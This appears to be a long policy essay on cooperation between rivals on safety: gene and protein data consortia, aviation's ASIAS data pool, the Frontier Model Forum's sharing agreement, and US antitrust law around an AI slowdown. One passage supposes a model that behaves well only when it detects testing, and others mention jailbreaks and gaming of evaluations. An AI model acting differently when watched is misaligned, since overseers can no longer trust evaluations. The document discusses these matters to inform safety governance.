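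This approach delayed the release of data. The Human Genome Project's laboratories aimed to release new DNA sequences within 24 hours, whereas the SNP Consortium held each batch back until it had mapped the markers and filed its patent application. A research group would have less need for such filings today. In 2013 the United States began giving patents to the first inventor to file, so prompt publication now provides most of the same protection.

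The SNP Consortium had set out to find 300,000 markers. By the end of 2001, the public had access to about 1.4 million.

The International HapMap Project, which built on this map, tried using a licence to keep its data open. Users had to promise not to take out patents that restricted other people's access to the data. But the promise made it hard to merge the data into public databases that imposed no conditions, and the project dropped the licence in December 2004.

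### Open results and confidential requests

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) takes a simpler approach and does not patent its results. Since the early 2000s, drug companies, charities and governments have paid it to work out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins. Chemists use these structures to design drugs that attach to a protein and change what it does. The SGC puts its structures in a free public database, the Protein Data Bank, and its sponsors get no early access. They can still patent drugs they design using the structures.

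The sponsors pay for a say in which proteins the SGC studies. Their requests could reveal their plans, because a company that asks for a particular protein is probably working on a drug that targets it. Each sponsor therefore nominates its proteins in confidence, and the SGC combines the nominations into one secret list. When a new structure appears in the database, a rival cannot tell which sponsor asked for it.

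In *Open Data Partnerships between Firms and Universities*, a study of the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), Perkmann and Schildt (2015) describe "mediated revealing". A company tells a neutral organisation what problem it wants solved, and the organisation gets academic scientists to work on it without exposing the company's plans to competitors.

This arrangement also reduces free-riding, because sponsors can ask the SGC to study particular proteins. A company that pays nothing can download every structure, but it has to hope that the SGC will eventually study the proteins it cares about.

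The SGC released more than 1,000 structures in its first decade, but that count does not show whether free access led other scientists to do more research than they would have under a more restrictive rule.

### What happened when access was restricted

The best evidence on that question comes from Celera, a company that competed with the Human Genome Project. Celera sequenced parts of the human genome before the public project did and sold access to its data. Academics could look at the data without paying but could not pass it on freely, and companies that wanted to develop products from it had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost this control over each gene when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

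Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had controlled with genes that had been public from the start, and also followed individual genes as they passed into the public domain. Celera's control reduced later scientific research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The restrictions lasted about two years, but the affected genes still lagged behind years later.

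Gene patents seem to have done much less damage. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so an application's success depends partly on luck. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or products.

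The difference probably arose because a patent has to describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera's contracts restricted who could use and share the data. If so, a rule against patents does little good when the information stays secret. AI developers protect much of their work by keeping model weights, training methods and test results to themselves. An AI safety consortium that gave up patents but let each developer decide what to publish could therefore still lose most of the benefits of openness.

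Both studies are about genes, and a drug or diagnostic test takes longer to develop than most AI software, so the 20 to 30 percent figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. But it shows that even a temporary restriction can discourage work that people would otherwise have done.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of AI safety result

Most alignment methods should go straight into the public domain, with no patents and no early access for sponsors. A technique that makes models less likely to deceive people does the most good if every developer uses it, and a developer that cannot get it may release a less safe model. Negative results should be public too. If one team spends six months on a training method that doesn't work, other teams can avoid repeating the experiment only if they hear about it. Researchers have little to gain from writing up failures, so a funder could withhold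 the last part of a grant until they do.

Developers may object that their methods are trade secrets. SEMATECH's members had similar worries, but GAO found that many of them discovered, once they started talking, that their secrets and problems were much the same.

A developer may be happy to share a solution but reluctant to admit that it has the problem. For example, if its newest model behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it, asking a consortium to study this could alert journalists and competitors. A confidential list like the SGC's could prevent this, since developers could nominate problems privately and the consortium could publish the research without saying who had asked for it. If the problem is already putting users at risk, however, the developer should still report it, even if the research request stays confidential.

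Test questions need to stay private. If a consortium publishes the questions it uses to check whether a model can help with a biological attack, the questions and their answers can end up in the training data for later models. A developer could also teach its model to refuse those questions without making it any safer. In either case, the score would no longer measure whether the model can help with an attack.

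A trusted third party should therefore keep test questions that are still in use secret from the public and from the developers. This rules out SEMATECH's approach, because early access for members would give the questions to the companies whose models they are meant to test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. The third party could let independent experts inspect them under confidentiality agreements, and could publish old questions once it had replaced them, provided they contained nothing dangerous.

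A consortium should disclose findings about dangerous capabilities in stages. The developer and the responsible government body need the full details immediately so they can act. Other developers may also need a warning, because their models may have the same capabilities. The public should learn what the evaluators found, but not the prompts or procedures that would help someone misuse the model.

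The contract should set a deadline for this public summary, so that the developer can't postpone it indefinitely. Security researchers set similar deadlines for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for instance, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A dangerous ability in an AI model may be harder to remove than a software bug, which is a good reason to delay the technical details for longer but a weaker reason to delay the summary.

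Some safety tools also improve products. Software that shows why a model gave a wrong answer can help researchers look for deception and help a developer build a more reliable coding assistant. SEMATECH's worry about free-riding applies more strongly to such tools, because rivals could use them to win customers from the companies that paid for them. A short head start for the sponsors, like SEMATECH's six to nine months, could be a reasonable return for their money.

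Sponsors' head start should cover only commercial use. Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) already allow exclusive rights within an agreed field, so a contract could give sponsors a few months of exclusive use of a tool in commercial products and let academics and government evaluators use it for safety research from the first day. If sponsors insist on exclusive rights for years, the tool is probably valuable enough for them to fund without public money.

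Some results will fit more than one of these descriptions. A new way of getting past a model's safeguards, for example, is a research method, but it may also be dangerous to publish. The developer should not classify such results alone, because it could call an embarrassing finding too dangerous to release. Grant agreements could name an independent reviewer to classify disputed results, and require a public notice whenever the reviewer withholds one.

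## How rivals pool confidential data

The SNP Consortium's members could publish their map of genetic markers because it contained nothing embarrassing to anyone. Companies find it harder to share records of their mistakes. If an airline's pilots keep approaching a runway too fast, other airlines would benefit from knowing, but the airline that tells them risks bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble with its regulator. US airlines have pooled such information since October 2007, when the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS).

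### How flight data and staff reports reach the pool

The most sensitive data come from two voluntary programmes that airlines run. In one, an airline analyses the readings that its aircraft record in flight, such as speed and altitude. In the other, pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems, including their own rule violations, to the airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary action. These reports can explain events that appear in the flight readings.

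An airline that joins ASIAS signs an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and acts as the trusted third party. The airline removes the names of the crew and the company before sending any data, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. NBAA (2017), a business aviation association, says the names are removed after the data is collected, so practice may differ between airlines and smaller operators.

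MITRE then makes the records comparable. Airlines categorize their staff reports differently and often mention the location only in the text, so MITRE sorts the reports into one set of categories and extracts the place names. Its analysts also combine the airlines' data with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. But they cannot repair bad data. One airline told the auditors that it captured only 60 to 75 percent of its flight recordings each month because it lacked maintenance staff to download them, and MITRE could only ask it to improve.

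### Who may use the data

An executive board controls every use of the pooled data. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations. The principles in ASIAS's *Mission* allow the data to be used only to find and reduce system-wide safety problems, and forbid punitive use.

An airline can log in to compare its own record with an average for similar airlines. MITRE must therefore be able to tell whose data are whose, so the anonymity protects an airline more from its rivals and its regulator than from MITRE. Outside researchers get much less access. For a recent data competition, ASIAS offered teams only those confidential datasets whose owners had explicitly agreed to share them.

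Few FAA staff can query the confidential data either. In 2013 the agency had about 70 accounts, mainly for people who managed ASIAS or worked on its studies. The inspectors who oversee airlines generally had no access, because the FAA had never intended the data for surveillance.

This restriction makes sense for records that could expose a particular airline, since airlines might otherwise stop contributing. It is harder to defend for national trends, which inspectors could use without knowing where the data came from. If one type of aircraft were setting off unusual numbers of warnings across the country, an inspector could look for the same problem at a local airline. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74 percent told the auditors that national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to supply trends by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015.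 Inspectors still didn't have them when the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) checked again.

### How a finding becomes a safety measure

ASIAS has no power to change how airlines fly. Its board chooses a subject, assigns a team to study it, and sends the approved findings to a group that can arrange a response. For airline safety, that group is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government and industry formed together in the late 1990s. It decides whether airlines, manufacturers or the FAA should act, and ASIAS then monitors whether the response works.

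The first ASIAS study looked at cockpit alarms that warn pilots they are about to hit the ground. Pilots in Northern California had reported a growing number of false or overcautious warnings, which is dangerous because pilots may learn to ignore the alarm. Analysts used the pooled data to find other places with frequent warnings. The safety team adopted its first measures from this work in 2009.

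Aircraft approaching two parallel runways at Denver were setting off collision alarms. In 2022, a joint team from the FAA and industry used ASIAS analysis to choose a new approach to one of the runways, angled by three degrees. According to ASIAS, the change ended a decade of work on the risk.

Few safety measures came from confidential ASIAS data at first. The auditors counted 76 measures from the safety team in 2013, and only 5 of them had resulted from that data. Aviation Week's undated article *What ASIAS Has Wrought* puts the number at 19.

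### How much safer pooling made flying

Seven airlines joined the pool in 2007. By September 2020 it covered 41 airlines that carried out 99 percent of US airline operations, and the programme now lists 45 airlines, 161 private and on-demand operators and 17 helicopter operators. In 2013, members carried out 95 percent of airline operations, but the pool had flight recordings for only about 41 percent. Some older aircraft could not make suitable recordings, and some airlines had no programme for analysing them.

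Most of the improvement in the accident record came before ASIAS could have had any effect. After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but ASIAS completed its first study only in 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied the causes of past accidents and got airlines to adopt remedies, has a stronger claim to credit for the fall. Better aircraft and cockpit warning systems also helped.

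After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, no accident involving a US passenger airliner killed more than one person until January 2025. ASIAS may have contributed to this record, but its effect is almost impossible to measure. Nearly every airline belongs, so there is no comparison group of non-members, and fatal crashes were already so rare that preventing one or two more would barely change the statistics. The stronger evidence for ASIAS is that analysts found specific hazards, such as the one at Denver, which were then fixed.

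### What the pool missed in Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, which Homendy chairs. There had been plenty of warning. From October 2021 to December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. After the accident, analysts searched the ASIAS staff reports and found 85 from pilots about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes there since early 2020.

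ASIAS had access to the proximity data, but nobody there was actively monitoring them. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS but could not see those data. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flights.

Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator that found out changed its procedures.

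Better data alone might not have prevented the collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that stretch of the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The safety board now wants the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a close call and to create a public database of close encounters.

An AI data pool could fail for similar reasons. A developer that does not join may be the source of the risk, as the Army was. Anonymity can also keep a company from learning that its model was involved in an incident, so whoever holds the data needs a way to warn that company privately.

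### Giving everyone the data, or moving none of it

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative avoids much of the confidentiality problem by collecting new data that no company owns. The US National Institutes of Health, drug companies and charities launched it in 2004 to find measurements that track the disease, which would make new drugs easier to test. Researchers follow volunteers for years with brain scans, memory tests and samples of blood and spinal fluid, and put the results in an online archive.

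Qualified researchers anywhere can apply for access, and the sponsors get the data on the same terms. Users must promise not to pass the data on or try to identify the volunteers. As with the SNP Consortium, a drug company that pays nothing can use the results, but the sponsors paid anyway because they wanted a study too large and slow for any of them to run alone. Equal access would suit safety data that an AI consortium creates itself, such as test results on openly available models, but it would not persuade a developer to hand over its incident records.

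From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained a model together without moving their confidential data or showing it to one another. They did this through MELLODDY, a European project under the Innovative Medicines Initiative. Each company's data included years of results from testing chemical compounds, which could reveal what drugs it was trying to develop.

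Every company started with a neural network in two parts. The first part, which all ten shared, turned a molecule's structure into a set of features. The second part was private and used those features to predict the results of the company's own tests. Each company trained both parts on its own data, on computers it controlled, and sent out only the changes to the shared part. The software masked these changes so that the others could see the combined result but not any one company's contribution. Each company received the combined update and repeated the process.

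The ten companies had more than 2.6 billion measurements between them, covering over 21 million molecules. Each got better models than it could train alone, but the gains were small. The partners reported improvements of up to 4 percent in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and typically 2 percent in estimating how active they were. The models' ability to make confident predictions about new types of molecule rose by about 10 percent. Gains were larger for tests of drug safety and of how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

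AI developers could use the same method to train a filter that recognises attempts to misuse their models, without giving one another their customers' conversations. The method would be poor for investigating an incident, because investigators couldn't read the records to work out what had happened. ASIAS moved towards closer pooling for a similar reason. In its early years, analysts queried data on separate private servers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. In 2015, the participants agreed to combine their records flight by flight to get a fuller picture of what caused safety problems. A 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway was possible only with these combined records.

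### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

AI's closest counterpart to ASIAS is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, they fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board. The Forum says it does not lobby. It supports outside research through its AI Safety Fund.

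All the members at the time signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
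- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information shared through it, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents among the permitted uses. For example, if one developer discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can send the technique to the other members so they can test for and block it.

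In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information under the agreement. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any.

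Outsiders cannot check much of this. The February update contains no figures, so it is unclear whether all six members contributed regularly or one supplied nearly everything. It also omits how quickly members warned one another and whether the recipients fixed the problems. A member could be withholding its most embarrassing findings. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the full text, so the public does not know what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information.

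Companies can disclose a good deal about misuse without publishing working jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists at least eight public reports on misuse of OpenAI's models that the company released between February 2024 and October 2025.

### How the aviation and AI arrangements compare

| | ASIAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral holder | MITRE holds the data. Government, industry and labour representatives control their use. | The Forum runs the exchange. Its money and its board come from the members. |
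| Protection for those who report | Staff can report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and nobody may use the pooled data punitively. | The agreement limits how members use information and protects their intellectual property. The published summaries mention no protection for individual staff. |
| Government access | The FAA has seats on the board and a limited number of accounts. Its inspectors are mostly excluded. | The agreement has so far covered only member companies. |
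| Common format | MITRE translates staff reports into shared categories. | The Forum has a first version of a rating scale for one kind of jailbreak. |
| Public reporting | The FAA publishes some safety alerts from ASIAS findings, and government auditors have examined the programme. | The Forum publishes general updates without figures. |

Airlines might accept an outside holder more easily than AI developers would, because they mostly fly the same aircraft to the same airports. Carmakers are a closer comparison because they compete by selling their own designs, and they share safety data with MITRE and the US transport department through a partnership modelled on ASIAS (MITRE, 2023). An independent holder is therefore a realistic option for the Forum, and it would be better placed to notice if a member stopped contributing.

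The difference in who gets protection may matter more. A pilot who makes a mistake has a personal reason to report it, since doing so can protect them from punishment. An engineer who sees a model behave dangerously in a test has to rely on their employer to tell the Forum. An AI pool could accept confidential reports directly from developers' staff and have every member promise by contract not to retaliate.

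The Forum also argues that sharing information voluntarily should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. That is reasonable for near misses, and ASIAS depends on a similar promise. It would be a bad rule for serious incidents, since a developer could warn its rivals without telling the government. The Forum treats formal reports of serious incidents as a separate system, as does aviation, where an airline that has an accident must notify the National Transportation Safety Board whether or not it contributes to ASIAS.

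Governments get some information directly from developers. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, and recommended strengthening existing channels before building new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share and on when information given to an agency could become public. But a government that hears from each developer separately may miss a pattern that only the combined data would reveal. The Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments. The FAA's place on the ASIAS board is a useful precedent because it gives the government a say in what analysts study without giving inspectors each airline's records.

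The Frontier Model Forum has started to address the lack of a common format. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a way to score jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. Assessors consider how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The scale does not cover biological risks or models that act against their instructions, so developers would need other categories to compare those incidents.

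The lack of public reporting would be the easiest gap to close. The Forum could publish how many warnings members shared in each category, how many members contributed, how long warnings typically took to arrive and how many recipients confirmed a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker. An outside auditor could check them against the confidential records, much as the inspector general did when counting the few safety measures that had come from ASIAS's confidential data.

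## What competition law lets rivals do together

Chip makers, drug companies and airlines had to talk to their competitors before they could share research or data, and antitrust authorities are suspicious of such talks. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A customer who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times the loss.

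### The cooperative research acts

In 1984, three years before chip makers founded SEMATECH, the U.S. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act to make joint research less risky. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Congress said in 1993 that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as a barrier to useful cooperation.

The amended statute, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, covers experiments, tests of engineering techniques and prototypes, and exchanges of research information. Courts must judge such joint ventures under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win merely by showing that rivals made an agreement. If a claim is frivolous, the plaintiff must pay the venture's legal costs. The Department of Justice's staff guide, also titled *National Cooperative Research and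 Production Act of 1993*, explains that both rules apply automatically.

The limit on damages applies only if the venture notifies the government. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, the members must tell the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what they plan to do. The government then publishes a short notice that names the members and describes the research in general terms. It keeps the rest of the filing confidential. The venture must file again within 90 days whenever its membership changes.

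If a court found that a research venture had broken competition law and cost its customers $50 million, the members would normally owe $150 million. If they had notified the government of the venture, they would owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs.

Notifying the department does not mean it has approved the project. Staff read each filing for signs of an antitrust problem, and they publish the notice even if they decide to investigate. The damages limit covers only the conduct that the filing describes, so a consortium that registered a project on testing AI models could still face triple damages if its members then agreed on prices.

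The 1993 and 2004 extensions add conditions. A production venture gets the damages limit only if its main factories are in the United States and its owners come from countries that treat American companies fairly. Under the 2004 extension, a standards body must be open, balance the interests of its participants, allow appeals and work by consensus. The extension protects the body but not the companies that take part in it.

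Several activities fall outside the definition of a joint venture:

- exchanging information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require
- dividing up a market
- restricting what members produce or sell outside the venture
- restricting members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing confidential information or the venture's results.

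These activities are not automatically illegal, but the companies lose the statute's protection. A court may then treat the agreement as illegal per se, and a winning plaintiff can collect triple damages.

### The smog case

In the 1950s, American carmakers began joint research on the exhaust fumes that caused smog in Los Angeles. They worked through the Automobile Manufacturers Association and agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free. The arrangement looked like a good research consortium, because each company could use what the others had learned.

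In January 1969, the Department of Justice sued the association along with General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would gain an advantage by announcing or fitting a device before the others.

In one example, the government alleged that the carmakers had agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust-cleaning devices before the 1967 model year, although they could have done it sooner. In 1964 California approved devices from several independent manufacturers, which triggered a state law requiring exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with equipment of their own.

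The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. They agreed to stop obstructing the development of pollution controls and to license their patents on the technology royalty-free to anyone who applied. The settlement also limited their exchanges of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

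### The diesel case

The European case concerned a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology.

The European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company therefore knew that its rivals would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, though all had the technology to do so.

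In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted their part and settled, although Volkswagen objected that the Commission was punishing technical cooperation for the first time and that no customer had suffered. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on limits to technical development.

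The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop dosing software. These activities made the technology cheaper or easier to use without stopping any company from fitting a bigger tank and selling a cleaner car.

A research consortium can apply the same test to its own rules. A member that learns something useful should be free to act on it sooner or go further than the others. The diesel companies gave up that freedom when they agreed on tank sizes, and the American carmakers allegedly gave it up when they coordinated their dates.

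The smog case also shows why rivals should be careful about presenting a joint position to a regulator. A regulator usually knows less about the technology than the companies do, and it learns a lot from their disagreements. If the companies agree to give the same date for installing a safeguard, the regulator may mistake a business decision for a technical limit. An AI consortium could publish joint research on what is feasible, but each developer should give the government its own estimate of how soon it can install a safeguard.

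### Joint research and shared tests in AI

Joint alignment research fits the statute well. Suppose five developers pay for a project on detecting deception in AI models, and each remains free to use the results and run competing projects. The researchers may need to know how much computing power an experiment used. But the project could lose its protection if the members exchanged planned prices or launch dates for their next models, which the researchers do not need.

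Shared testing also carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust trouble may be one reason. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model can learn how far ahead the rival is and roughly when the product will reach the market. A trusted third party could reduce this problem by testing each model and giving the results only to its developer, much as MITRE keeps airlines from seeing one another's records.

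The developers should also treat a shared test as a minimum. Agreeing not to run or advertise additional tests would repeat the diesel companies' mistake. A developer that tests more thoroughly than its rivals should be able to say so and win customers with it.

### Release thresholds and slowdowns

A shared release threshold is a level of danger above which no participating developer would release a model. For example, developers might agree to hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon until they have added effective safeguards. Such a rule limits what the developers sell, so it falls outside the cooperative research statute. A court might still uphold it under the rule of reason, since many industries have safety standards. But large companies can use a safety standard to keep competitors out.

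Companies can use a shared standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people recruited to vote against approving plastic conduit. A competitor that made plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel makers from antitrust liability. An AI release threshold could similarly shut out smaller developers if the largest ones chose tests that only they could afford.

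Developers can reduce the legal risk by deciding separately. Each could adopt a threshold published by an independent standards body, such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without promising its rivals anything. A threshold set by law would be safer still, because developers would be required to follow it.

An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test notifies its competitors, and all of them pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards. He thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily treat it as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust offence. A short pause to fix a specific flaw would be easier to defend than an open-ended slowdown, though neither would qualify for the statute's protection.

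A clause in OpenAI's charter comes close to what competition law prohibits. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that nears building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could probably decide alone to stop competing without breaking the law. Assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, which would create an agreement between the two companies.

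The analogy with the carmakers is weaker here. The carmakers limited competition that could have made cars cleaner sooner, whereas a slowdown would limit the race between AI developers to build more powerful models. That race may make models more dangerous, and slowing it could leave more time for safety work.

US courts have been unwilling to accept the argument that rivals may limit competition to protect safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Under the rule of reason, judges consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and defendants cannot argue that competition itself is bad for the public. AI developers that defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition makes AI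 unsafe would face the same objection.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

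Huamani (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that the executives' public exchange was part of an illegal agreement. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

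The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US courts generally protect rivals that jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Much of the case may therefore depend on whether the executives were supporting a public policy or making commitments to one another.

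The reported evidence of an agreement consists mostly of public statements. An executive can endorse a rival's proposal without promising to carry it out, and the subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. The case appears to have had no ruling or settlement by early December 2026. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers at other companies will notice that public support for a slowdown was enough to prompt a lawsuit.

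### The case for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested in his essay that the government mediate discussions between developers or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

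The two positions are compatible if they are about different activities. Developers can already do research and testing together, as Altman's reply implies, but a binding agreement to slow down is much harder to justify under existing law.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption worry that companies abandon useful projects before anyone hears of them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that these lost projects account for most of the harm from legal uncertainty. This is plausible, but abandoned projects leave little evidence, so nobody knows how much AI safety work antitrust law has prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to test only released models may reflect fear of antitrust law, but a wish to protect trade secrets could also explain it.

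Felstead proposes two ways to write an exemption. Congress could amend the cooperative research statute to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The second approach would help developers warn one another about dangerous flaws, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, but it would not by itself allow them to agree to slow development.

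The cybersecurity law also shows that exemptions can expire. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a temporary extension would keep the law's protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew them through 2035. A research consortium that relied on a similar exemption might have to stop sharing information if Congress did not renew it in time.

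An antitrust exemption for AI has had some support in Congress. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks.

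The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' later request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had proposed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

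### The case for guidance only

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals should get special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The published answers are anonymous and come without an exact tally, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many antitrust lawyers share them.

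One expert observed that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another argued that technology might soon make a rule written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. This second expert also thought antitrust agencies were unqualified to weigh lost competition against greater safety, and warned that accepting safety as a justification for less competition could lead to accepting many other social and economic goals.

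A few experts disagreed with the majority. One wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had shown their own incentives would not make them protect the public. Another thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to prevent a slippery slope.

The government currently offers little guidance. In December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026. The Mercatus Center has urged the agencies to cover safety testing and standards explicitly.

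ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the withdrawal for removing "safety zones", which described collaborations the agencies would not normally challenge. But the old safety zone for research usually required at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration. A consortium of almost every leading AI developer might not have met that condition, so restoring the old text might not help it much.

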